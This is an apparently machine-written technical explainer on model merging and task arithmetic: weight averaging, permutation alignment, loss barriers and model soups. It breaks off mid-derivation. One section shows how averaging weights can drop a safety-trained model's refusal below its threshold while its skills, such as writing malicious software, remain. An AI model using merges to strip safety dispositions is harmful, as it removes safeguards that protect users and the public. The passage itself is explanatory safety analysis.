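# Model merging and task arithmetic as recombination of copied weights

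## What happens when two copied models are combined

Model merging makes a new neural network by doing arithmetic on the stored numbers of existing ones. A program reads the files of two or more models, applies a formula to the numbers at each position, and writes the results to a new file, without training the new network on data. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, uses a slightly broader definition that allows "little or no optimization". Wolfe, in *Model Merging*, traces the idea to the mid-1990s, when researchers proposed averaging the numbers inside several small networks instead of keeping every network and combining their answers. The models that enter a merge are called parents, and many more are available now. Hugging Face, a public repository, held more than three million models by 2026, and Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*,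 notes that most of them derive from a few large pretrained ones.

The word "parent" suggests a comparison with sexual reproduction, which Gilestro, who works in a department of life sciences, tests. How well the comparison holds depends on what passes from parent to merged model.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing a list of numbers through a series of layers. Most of a layer's computation is a matrix multiplication, Wx, where x is the incoming list and W is a grid of fixed numbers. The numbers in these grids are the network's weights, or parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights. Simple nonlinear functions between the multiplications keep the series from reducing to a single matrix. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can do entirely different things.

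Training starts from random weights and repeatedly measures the network's error on examples, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A long first round on general data produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains that base model further on narrower data, such as medical questions or Python code. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the pretrained weights and ΔΦ is the change, which the merging literature calls a task vector. ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights, so an ordinary fine-tuned model is a second full-size file in which most of the numbers have changed slightly.

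That gets expensive. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and a hundred fine-tuned versions would take about 35 terabytes. Hu and colleagues' remedy was to leave the base model frozen and to train a small set of changes beside it, an adapter. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, they train only two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the layer computes with

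W = W₀ + BA.

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. If W₀ is 12,288 by 12,288 and r is 4, A and B together have 98,304 entries, compared with about 151 million for an unrestricted change. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and training starts from the unchanged base model. The file for one GPT-3 task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes with r = 4 and adapters on only two of the matrices in each attention block (the part of a language model that relates words to one another).

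An engineer can keep an adapter in its own file or add BA into W₀, after which the model runs exactly as fast as the base. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA gives back W₀. In practice, rounding can leave small errors, so anyone who needs the exact base model should reload the original file.

Reloading works because copying a weight file loses nothing. Safetensors, a common format for such files, holds only numerical data: PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes a simple header followed by raw buffers, with no executable content. The header, according to the format's documentation on Docs.rs, lists for each block of weights a name, a number type, a shape and the byte positions where the block begins and ends. A weight in a 16-bit type is one of 65,536 possible patterns of bits, and a copy either has the same pattern or it does not. Comparing checksums of two files settles the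 matter in seconds, and the thousandth copy is as good as the first. (Converting a model to a coarser number type is a different operation, and that one does lose something.)

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls a digital model immortal because exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. He contrasts it with a learner, such as a brain, whose knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of analog hardware. That knowledge is lost with the hardware unless a younger learner acquires it by mimicking the older one's outputs, a process Hinton considers slow and painful.

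### One model from two, and the alternatives

Every merge has the general form

merged = f(base, parent A, parent B),

where f, the merge rule, is a formula that takes in weights and gives out weights. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, write it for any number of parents and require that all of them have the same architecture, so that each position in one file has a counterpart in the others. The base model appears in the formula because many rules look at how far each parent has moved away from it. A plain average ignores it.

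The two main alternatives to merging are ensembles and routing. An ensemble runs all the models on every input and averages their predictions. It works even if the parents' weights are incompatible, but the operator must store and run every model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, stress that a merged model takes no more compute to run than one of its parents. Routing also keeps the parents separate, but it takes less compute than an ensemble because it sends each input only to the model trained for it.

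The other is distillation, in which a new model trains on the outputs of an old one. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each possible answer, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the teacher may also be the average of a whole ensemble, so that one student replaces many models. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, and the two may have quite different architectures. Distillation requires a new round of training and produces an imperfect copy. Gilestro trained networks on their predecessors' output and compared them with an exact mathematical copier. The sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen, while the image-generating one concentrated on its most common outputs. The learners themselves introduced both kinds of error, in addition to the losses that come from using any finite sample of outputs.

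Averaging two models' weights is generally not equivalent to averaging their outputs, as an ensemble does, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by a weight w and then by a second weight v. If parent A has w = 1 and v = 3, and parent B has w = 3 and v = 1, both triple their input, and so does an ensemble of the two. Averaging their weights gives w = 2 and v = 2, so the merged network quadruples its input. Averaging two adapters' A matrices and B matrices separately causes the same problem, because the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products.

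Real parents that come from one base model are usually much closer together than these two, and averaging them often works, but in some settings it measurably reduces performance. Gilestro took a language model with 7 billion weights, trained three specialist adapters on it (for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic), and compared averaging the adapters with routing each question to the right one. On deliberately hard versions of the tasks, the average scored 0.41, no better than the best single specialist, while routing scored 0.50. On easy versions, which the base model could already handle fairly well, the two methods scored about the same. Each condition had only three training runs, though routing scored higher on the hard tasks in all three. Gilestro's explanation is that averaging dilutes each specialist's skill, which matters only on tasks where the specialist had improved on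 the base model.

### What is exact in a merge

The inputs to a merge are exact copies, and merging the same files with the same rule and settings normally gives the same model. However, computers round, and the last digit of a sum can depend on the order of the additions, so different hardware or software may produce very slightly different files. Some rules also draw random numbers, so repeating the merge requires the same random seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

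None of this makes the result a copy of either parent. Suppose that at some position parent A has the weight 0.2 and parent B has 0.6. An average uses the formula

merged = (1 − λ) × first + λ × second,

where λ, the mixing weight, is the share given to the second parent. With λ = 0.5 the merged weight is 0.4, a value that neither parent had. Nor does 0.4 reveal where it came from, since parents with 0.1 and 0.7 would have given the same number. The exception is a position where the parents agree. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and left the other large blocks of each layer frozen, so two adapters made in that way on one base share those frozen blocks, and averaging the two models returns them unchanged.

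A merging rule can also pick one parent's weight, such as whichever lies farther from the base model's. Suppose the base weight at this position is 0.3, parent A's is 0.2, and parent B's is 0.6. Parent A moved by 0.1 and parent B by 0.3, so the rule keeps 0.6 and discards 0.2.

Genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by breeding candidates, have long used both copying, where each value comes from one parent or the other, and averaging. *Dual-Individual Genetic Algorithm* (2025) trains small networks by cutting each row of a weight matrix at a random point and taking the first part from one parent and the rest from the other. The paper notes that this procedure alone will never produce a weight of 0.3 if no network in the starting population has one. Averaging 0.2 and 0.6 with λ = 0.25 does produce 0.3. The paper averages only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its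 result, arguing that weights depend on one another too much to be averaged safely.

The names researchers give their merging rules are a poor guide to how the rules combine weights. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a "crossover" operator for language models, which in biology means an exchange of intact segments. Its formula adds a share of each parent's change from the base model to the base. Because the two shares sum to one, the base cancels out, leaving a weighted average of the parents.

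### Recombination, blending and particles

Genetic recombination takes place when an organism makes eggs or sperm. The two chromosomes of a pair, one from its mother and one from its father, line up and exchange segments, so the chromosome in the egg or sperm contains stretches of both. Apart from rare mutations, each stretch is a faithful copy. Much of recombination's value to a population comes from putting these existing parts together in new combinations. Two useful variants that arise in different individuals can end up in one descendant, whereas in an asexual population, as Gilestro explains, their lineages compete and one variant is lost. People who merge a mathematics model with a Japanese-language model hope to combine the models' abilities in much the same way. Unlike biological recombination, a merge passes on what the parents acquired in training, which is the kind of inheritance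 that Lamarck proposed and biologists rejected.

In blending inheritance, offspring take the average of their parents' values. If a red flower is crossed with a white one, the offspring are pink, and crossing those with each other produces only more pink flowers. Many nineteenth-century naturalists assumed that inheritance worked roughly this way, and Darwin's own theory of heredity implied it. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory of natural selection on the grounds that, under blending, a rare favourable trait would lose half its strength at every cross and fade before selection could act on it.

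In particulate inheritance, each unit comes intact from one parent or the other. Mendel inferred this from his crosses of pea plants, in which a trait could disappear for a generation and return undiminished. Darwin had seen a hint of it when he crossed two differently coloured sweet peas and found both colours, unblended, among the offspring from a single pod. A trait such as height can vary smoothly and look blended even when every unit is inherited intact. As *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* recounts, Fisher showed in 1918 that many separate genetic factors acting together can account for such variation.

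On this scale, weight averaging is at the blending end. Gilestro draws a direct parallel with Jenkin, noting that when only one of N parents has learned something, a plain average keeps that parent's change at 1/N of its strength. He calls this only an analogy, because his proof about dilution concerns averaged outputs, and averaging weights does not average outputs.

A rule that picks one parent's value for each weight is particulate, and its unit is a single weight. Layer stacking is also particulate, but its unit is a whole layer. The person making the merge copies layers from each parent and arranges them in sequence, sometimes producing a deeper network than either parent. *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a hybrid method that keeps some neurons of each parent intact within a layer and fuses the rest. The resulting network is larger than an ordinary merge and smaller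 than an ensemble.

Particulate rules pass on each weight unchanged, but they can still destroy a function that both parents share. In the toy network, both parents triple their input. Taking w from parent A and v from parent B makes both weights equal 1, so the merged network returns its input unchanged. The opposite choice makes both equal 3, so the network multiplies its input by nine. Averaging comes closer to the parents, with a multiplier of four. The particulate rules fail here because a single weight does very little by itself and works together with the others in its own network, from which these rules can separate it. Stacking keeps more of each parent's weights together, but wherever a layer from one parent follows a layer from the other, it receives inputs unlike those it had in training. Genes have a milder version of this problem, called epistasis, in which the value of one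 variant depends on which others accompany it.

### Skills and dispositions

People merge models to get certain behaviour, which may be a skill or a disposition, and the two need separate tests. A skill is competence at a task, such as solving arithmetic problems or translating Japanese, and a tester can usually score it against correct answers. A disposition is a tendency, such as refusing harmful requests, flattering the user or admitting ignorance. Skills and dispositions can vary independently. For example, a model may be able to write malicious software but refuse to do so, and a merge that kept the ability but lost the refusal would look like a complete success on a programming test. All of Gilestro's language-model results rely on programs that mark answers right or wrong, so they provide evidence about skills but almost no evidence about dispositions.

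Inheriting weights guarantees neither. Dispositions may also change unexpectedly in a merge because many of them show up as a choice between two actions. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses a request whenever some internal signal exceeds 1, and that the signal is 0.2 in one parent but safety training has raised it to 1.4 in the other. If the merge also averages the signal, it falls to 0.8, and the merged model no longer refuses even though the weights blended smoothly. This is the reverse of Fisher's point about height, because here the inheritance is continuous and the trait is all-or-nothing. If the safety-trained parent's signal had been 1.9, the average would have been 1.05 and the merged model would still refuse.

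Some conflicts have no good average. Gilestro describes parents that have learned different conventions for answering the same kind of question, one replying "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". Both replies may be correct, but the merged model can give only one, so it will be wrong by at least one parent's convention, whatever the merge rule. The weight file doesn't flag such conflicts. Its header lists names, number types, shapes and positions, but doesn't mark which weights a refusal or a habit of answering depends on.

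## Checking whether two models can be merged

Two networks can compute the same function, and averaging their weights can still produce a useless network. The smallest example has one input x and two hidden units (often called neurons), which compute the intermediate values between input and output. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each result by an outgoing weight and adds the two products.

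Suppose the incoming weights are (1, −1) and the outgoing weights are also (1, −1). Then

f(x) = 1 × ReLU(x) + (−1) × ReLU(−x) = x.

If x is 3, the first unit gives 3, the second gives 0, and the output is 3. If x is −2, the first unit gives 0, the second gives 2, and the outgoing weight of −1 makes the output −2.

Swapping the two units, along with their outgoing weights, changes the incoming and outgoing weights to (−1, 1) each. The function stays the same because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. But the original and swapped networks have opposite weights, 1 and −1, in all four positions, so their average has only zeros and outputs 0 for every input. Other mixing weights help only partly. With mixing weight λ, the merged network computes (1 − 2λ)²x, so λ = 0.25 gives a quarter of the correct output.

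Copying whole units fails as well. If the merged network takes its first unit from the first parent and its second from the swapped one, it gets two copies of the same unit and lacks the other. Both copies have incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1, so the network computes 2 × ReLU(x), which doubles positive inputs and returns 0 for negative ones.

### Permutation symmetry and competing conventions

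The same thing can happen in any layer. If P is a permutation matrix, which reorders a list, then the replacements

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

reorder the units of one layer (with weights W₁ and biases b₁) and make the next layer, W₂, read them in the new order. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the network's output does not change. This is permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a network with three layers of 512 units, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Training from random weights settles on one arrangement by chance, so two separate runs will almost certainly put the same job in different places.

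Researchers who evolved neural networks with genetic algorithms encountered this difficulty decades ago and called it the competing conventions problem. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (Uriot and Izzo, 2020) describes their responses. Some researchers gave up crossover and used only mutation and selection. Thierens sorted each layer's units by their biases, which gives all reordered copies of a network the same layout but doesn't account for what the units do. Montana and Davis paired units that responded similarly to the same inputs. NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and grows them, marks each unit with its origin and recombines only units with the same marker.

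Uriot and Izzo's method measures how strongly each unit in one parent network correlates with each unit in the other, reorders one parent's units to match, and then averages the two networks' weights. On two standard image datasets, the offspring of small networks kept their parents' abilities and reached a lower validation loss than either parent. They compare the alignment step to the pairing of chromosomes in genetic recombination, and warn that some units have no counterpart in the other network.

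### The loss barrier

A tester can detect this kind of incompatibility by measuring the loss, a number that falls as a model's errors shrink, at points along the straight line between the parents' weights. Each point on that line is a merged model with its own λ. If A and B are the parents' weights and L is the loss, the loss barrier is

barrier = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of [L((1 − λ)A + λB) − (1 − λ)L(A) − λL(B)].

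The barrier is the greatest amount by which a merged model's loss exceeds the average of its parents' losses, weighted in the same proportions as the merge. For the swapped toy networks, with squared error as the loss and inputs of 1 and −1, both parents have a loss of 0 and the midpoint has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1.

This version of the formula comes from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021). An older version subtracts the plain average of the two parents' losses, which is misleading when those losses differ. If the losses are 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss rises linearly from one parent to the other, the older formula gives a barrier of 0.2 even though there is no hump, while the newer one gives zero.

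Two models are linearly mode connected if they have similar losses and the barrier between them is about zero. The word "linearly" distinguishes this from the curved low-loss paths that researchers had already found between independently trained networks. The distinction matters for merging because the average of two models lies on the straight line between them.

A zero barrier does not guarantee a good merge when the parents have different tasks. Suppose that on medical questions parent A has a loss of 0.4 and parent B, which never trained on them, has a loss of 1.2. If the midpoint model has a loss of 0.8, the average of the two, the barrier is zero, but the merge has lost half of A's advantage over B. A low barrier is evidence against a collapse like the toy network's but not against this kind of dilution.

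### Why a shared base model helps

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the term linear mode connectivity in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of a network with random starting weights on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' trained weights. For every network except a small one that reads handwritten digits, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had started with identical weights.

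Frankle and colleagues then trained one network for a while before copying it. They counted two copies as connected if the error rose by less than two percentage points. Copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, stayed connected to the end of training once the original had trained for 2,000 of its 63,000 steps (about 3%). ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the much bigger ImageNet dataset, needed about 20% of its training. Copies made later also had less time to drift apart, so for two of the networks they gave the late copies a full-length training run. The results were indistinguishable.

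Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base model made after pretraining, well past the point at which Frankle and colleagues' copies became stable. By then each unit has a function, and fine-tuning usually adjusts that function without moving it to another position. The base model therefore serves much the same purpose as NEAT's markers, because units in the same position in its fine-tuned copies have the same origin.

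In the toy network, suppose both parents are fine-tuned from a base with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1). Fine-tuning changes parent A's incoming weights to (1.2, −1), so it multiplies positive inputs by 1.2. It changes parent B's to (1, −1.2), so it multiplies negative inputs by 1.2. The average has incoming weights (1.1, −1.1) and multiplies every input by 1.1. The merged network does not collapse, but it keeps each parent's change at only half strength.

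Applying Frankle and colleagues' result to ordinary merging is still an inference, because their copies trained on the same data and the models being merged usually did not. They do cite one earlier experiment with different data, in which Nagarajan and Kolter trained small networks from the same starting weights on separate subsets of handwritten digits and found that test error stayed constant along the line between the trained weights. However, Ainsworth and colleagues cite 2022 work by Juneja and colleagues in which connectivity sometimes failed even between fine-tuned models. A shared base makes a low barrier likely enough that a merge is worth trying, but the merged model still needs testing.

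### Aligning models with no common start

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) distinguishes two ways to obtain connected models, spawning them from a common start or permuting one of them afterwards. Interest in permutation grew from a conjecture that Entezari and colleagues called bold. They proposed that if networks are wide enough, nearly all the solutions ordinary training finds would have no barrier between them once their units are reordered correctly.

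Their evidence was indirect. They could not try every order of the units, so they compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single trained network. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers looked alike, as one would expect if separate training runs differed mainly in the order of their units. Their proof covers only a wide network with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights.

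*Git Re-Basin* introduced a practical way to search for the right order. Its fastest method uses no data. It chooses the reordering π of parent B that makes the two sets of weights as similar as possible, by maximising the dot product A · π(B). In the toy example, undoing the swap raises this product from −4 to 4, so the method undoes it and averaging then works perfectly. For networks with more than two layers, finding the best reordering is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore optimise one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing improves. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. They also tried matching units by their outputs on training examples, and learning the order by training on the merged model's loss. The learned order gave the lowest barriers but took by far the most computation.

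On handwritten digits, all three methods brought the barrier to zero. Ainsworth and colleagues were also the first to reach a zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, but only after making the networks much wider than standard. On ImageNet the barrier fell by 67%. In another test, they split a dataset of 100 image classes so that each parent trained mostly on one half of the classes. The aligned merge had a lower test loss than either parent, but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than an ensemble of the two or a single model trained on all the data.

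Alignment also failed for narrow networks and for networks early in training, and Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. None of this refutes the conjecture, because ordinary training would not produce the constructed pair, and in the other cases the search may have missed a good order. Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for wide networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports evidence that convolutional image networks keep a notable barrier even after reordering. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu (2025) study the simplest case, two-layer ReLU networks. They show mathematically that the remaining barrier shrinks once the network is wide enough, although it does not shrink steadily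 across all widths. This fits the strong effect of width in the experiments.

Aligning three or more models is harder than aligning two. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the evidence supports a separate reordering for each pair of networks, but not a single order for each network that suits all the others. Crisostomi points out that mapping model A to B, B to C and C back to A can therefore leave the units in a different order from the original. Aligning every model to one reference avoids this problem, but he reports that the choice of reference can change results by double digits. *Git Re-Basin* aligns each model to the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may itself be a bad model, and instead merges models in pairs, then merges the results in pairs until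 one model remains.

### Transformers have more symmetries

Today's language models are transformers, and reordering units is only one way to rewrite a transformer's weights without changing its function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts these rewrites into four classes, each containing the one before.

Permutations apply to the units of the ordinary layers. Semi-permutations can also split a part into weighted shares, for example by replacing one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) with two half-strength copies. Orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections, apply to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every block reads and adds to. If the normalising step depends only on the list's length as a vector, rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weights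 to match leaves the output unchanged. The widest class allows any invertible matrix. Inside an attention head, two weight matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the scores unchanged. A simple example is doubling every entry in one matrix and halving every entry in the other.

A rotation mixes all the numbers in the stream, and no reordering can undo it. Theus and colleagues therefore search for a rotation as well as reorderings. They first match the models' weights, then repeatedly merge the two models with a λ between 0.4 and 0.6, measure the loss on training data, and adjust the alignment to lower it. These adjustments don't change what either parent computes. The table gives the loss barriers they measured between models trained from different random starts.

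| Alignment before merging | Image model, CIFAR-10 | Image model, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching the units' outputs | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The language model's barrier of 0.41 is much lower than 4.35 but still substantial. Language-model losses are normally measured in natural logarithms, so an extra 0.41 means that the merged model gives the correct next word-piece about two thirds of the probability its parents give it, on a geometric average. The GPT-2 models had only six layers, both parents had trained on the same books, and the best alignment needed training data, so the table does not show how to merge two large language models from different companies. *Optimizer-Induced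 Mode Connectivity* (2026) similarly summarises the field, saying that linear connectivity typically fails on the raw weights and often appears after alignment.

### The checks, in order

Someone with two candidate parents should start with the architecture. The file headers must list the same blocks of weights with the same shapes. The configuration files need a look too, because some settings, such as the number of attention heads, may leave no trace in the shapes. For language models the vocabularies must also agree, or row 500 of one parent's word table may belong to a different word-piece from row 500 of the other's. (Some search methods can combine models with different architectures, at greater cost.)

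The next check is whether both models were fine-tuned from the same base. A model's public description usually names its base, but developers often release several versions under similar names, so it helps to subtract the supposed base's weights from each parent's, treating both as vectors, and measure the length of the difference. If the base is right, this is normally a small fraction of the base's length. Independently trained weight matrices are close to perpendicular, so if they are equally long, their difference is about 1.4 times the length of either. A result anywhere near that means the base is wrong. Even models with a common ancestor may not be mergeable if they have had a lot of separate training since.

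The same subtraction yields the task vectors, τ_A and τ_B, whose size and angle are the third check. The cosine of the angle is

cos = (τ_A · τ_B) / (‖τ_A‖ ‖τ_B‖),

where ‖τ‖ is a vector's length. A value of 1 means that the two rounds of fine-tuning pushed the weights in the same direction, 0 that the directions are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. If one vector is ten times as long as the other, a plain average will consist mostly of the longer one's changes. Great length can also be a sign of prolonged fine-tuning, which earlier studies have found to make specialists harder to merge.

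The last check is to merge the models with λ = 0.5 and measure the loss on a small sample from each parent's task. Entezari and colleagues found that the barrier at the midpoint differed by less than 0.0001 from the one found by searching the whole line. But their pairs had trained on the same task. Parents trained on different tasks may have a lopsided loss curve, so a tester should try a few other values of λ before rejecting the pair. The tester should also measure task scores such as accuracy, because in the *Git Re-Basin* test with divided classes the loss improved but the accuracy did not.

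### How well measurements predict a good merge

Making and testing every possible merge is slow when there are many candidates, so knowing the outcome beforehand would help. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model on 20 classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs of the resulting models under five rules, repeating this for a second version of the image model. They also took 28 measurements of each pair before merging, including the size and angle of the task vectors.

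Zhou and colleagues measure success by dividing the merged model's accuracy on each task by the specialist's accuracy and averaging the two results. This measure is more generous than retention because it includes what the base model could already do. If the base scores 60% on a task, the specialist 90% and the merged model 75%, their measure is 0.83, while retention is 0.5.

Size and angle alone barely predicted whether a merge would succeed. The correlation between the cosine and success was below 0.1 under all five rules. The distance between the task vectors was a slightly better predictor, with its strongest correlation, −0.21, under one rule. The third check is therefore good for catching mistakes, such as a wrong base or a parent that fine-tuning barely changed, but it is a poor guide to which of two sound pairs will merge better.

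Combining the measurements worked better. Zhou and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of all 28, leaving out every pair that involved one task, and predicted the results for the omitted pairs. The average correlation between prediction and outcome ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the rule and the version of the model. The predictions therefore accounted for between about a fifth and a half of the variation in outcomes (the square of the correlation).

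The most useful measurements compared the parents' gradients, meaning the weight changes that would lower each model's loss on a few examples. Parents whose gradients differed greatly tended to merge badly under every rule. Removing the gradient measurements reduced the average correlation by 0.15 for one version of the model and 0.13 for the other, more than removing any other group. Zhou and colleagues' correlations are too weak to support their claim that similar gradients are necessary for a good merge. Gradient distance alone never correlated with success more strongly than −0.32, and the correlation was close to zero under TIES, a rule that trims small changes and resolves sign conflicts.

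The best predictors also depended on the merging rule. The similarity of the parents' internal outputs had a correlation of 0.57 with success under one rule and −0.08 under TIES. Even plain averaging and task arithmetic, which adds both task vectors to the base, had different sets of leading predictors. This is surprising because averaging two parents is the same as adding half of each task vector to the base, so the two rules differ only in the scaling coefficient. Apparently, changing the scale is enough to change which pairs merge well.

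*Will it Merge?* (2026) instead treats mergeability as a trait of each model's own changes. It scores a change by merging it with many others and checking how often the merged model keeps what the original had learned. Zhou and colleagues object that this work covers only adapters and relies mainly on one merge rule. Their own results are good evidence that the rule matters, but they don't rule out that some changes survive better than others, whatever they are merged with.

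Zhou and colleagues tested only pairs that shared an architecture and a base model, so their correlations apply to pairs that have already passed the first two checks. They merged only image classifiers, two at a time, and language models may behave differently. For a single pair, a trial merge is better evidence than any of these predictions, and it needs little more data, since the gradient measurements also require examples from each task. Prediction becomes worthwhile with a large collection, because a thousand fine-tuned models make 499,500 pairs, and even a correlation of 0.6 would help someone decide which pairs to try first.

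## Averaging weights and adding task vectors

The simplest way to merge two compatible parents is to average their weights. Task arithmetic, which adds the parents' weight changes to the base model, is nearly as simple and includes averaging as a special case. Both rules took their present form in 2022, and many later rules are attempts to fix their faults.

### Model soups

Fine-tuning involves many settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), and nobody knows the best combination in advance. Developers usually try many, keep the model that scores best on held-out data, and throw the rest away. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the models instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model that matches pictures with text descriptions, 72 times on ImageNet with different settings. The plain average of all 72 is a uniform soup:

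merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n,

where θᵢ stands for the weights of model i.

A greedy soup is more selective. The program ranks the models by accuracy on held-out images, starts with the best, and tries adding each of the others to the average in turn. It keeps a model only if the average's accuracy on those images does not fall. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ImageNet and on five related collections of harder or unusual images, such as sketches.

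| | ImageNet | Five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of all the models | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The uniform soup did slightly worse on ImageNet than the best single model, probably because some of the 72 models were poor or had trained at such high learning rates that they left the low-loss region. The greedy soup nearly matched the ensemble, which takes about 72 times as much computation to run. The greedy soup can never score below the best single model on the images used to select its members, but it can on new images. With a much larger image model, a greedy soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet. That was a record in 2022, but the best single model from the same search reached 90.78%.

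### Adding task vectors

A soup's parents have all learned the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined parents that had learned different ones. They took each parent's task vector τ (its weights minus the base model's) and merged the parents with

merged = base + s × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ),

where s is the scaling coefficient. With one parent, s = 1 gives back that parent and s = 0 gives the base model. With n parents, s = 1/n gives the plain average.

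"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" describes merges of eight specialist CLIP models, each fine-tuned on a different set of images, including handwritten digits, traffic signs, satellite photographs and cars. For each merge, the scaling factor s was chosen by testing values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on held-out images. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2%, while a single model trained jointly on all eight tasks reached 99.4%. Merged pairs from six text models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face kept 96.7% of the specialists' scores, with more variation from pair to pair.

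*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) repeated the eight-task merge with three versions of CLIP, and the merged models kept 76.5%, 80.0% and 88.8% of the specialists' accuracy. These percentages include what CLIP could already do, so the merged models kept a smaller share of the accuracy gained through fine-tuning. In the weakest version, average accuracy rose from 48.4% before the merge to 71.4% after it. Ilharco and colleagues' specialists from the same version averaged 90.2%, so the share of the gain kept was roughly (71.4 − 48.4) / (90.2 − 48.4) = 0.55. The same calculation for the strongest version gives about 0.70.

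### Subtraction and analogy

Subtracting a task vector makes a model worse at the task. When Ilharco and colleagues did this with the strongest CLIP model, average accuracy on the targeted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors of the same size barely affected the targeted tasks, so the drop depended on the direction of the change.

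Subtraction can also weaken a disposition. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model's perplexity, which rises as it gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on harmless comments reduced toxicity only to 1.8%. Subtraction had a smaller effect on the smallest GPT-2, where toxicity fell from 3.7% to 2.5%. Even the large model still needed considerable improvement on a set of especially provocative prompts. Subtraction works best when fine-tuning has taught the model a lot. If the base model already behaves in the unwanted way most of the time, further training on that behaviour changes little, and the task vector poorly indicates what to remove.

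Analogies combine addition and subtraction. If task A is to B as C is to D, the vector for D should be close to

τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A).

Suppose a developer has Yelp restaurant reviews but no labels marking which are favourable. Ilharco and colleagues took the task vector from training on labelled Amazon reviews, added one from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. For one text model, accuracy on Yelp rose from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. In another test, they estimated a vector for sketches of some objects from sketches of other objects and photographs of both. This raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average, about as much as labelling a hundred new examples would.

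"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" built a vector for recognising kings from the vectors for queens, men and women, and it raised the strongest CLIP model's accuracy from 0% to 100% on a set of 50 pictures. This is the paper's most striking analogy, but it is weaker evidence because the correct label in the test was the word "something", which the original model had no reason to choose. Part of the gain may come from learning to use that label for pictures of people.

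### The common part and the private parts

Simple arithmetic explains much of what averaging and addition do. Write each parent's task vector as a common part c, which all the parents share, plus a private part p:

τ₁ = c + p₁ and τ₂ = c + p₂.

Averaging the parents gives

base + c + ½p₁ + ½p₂,

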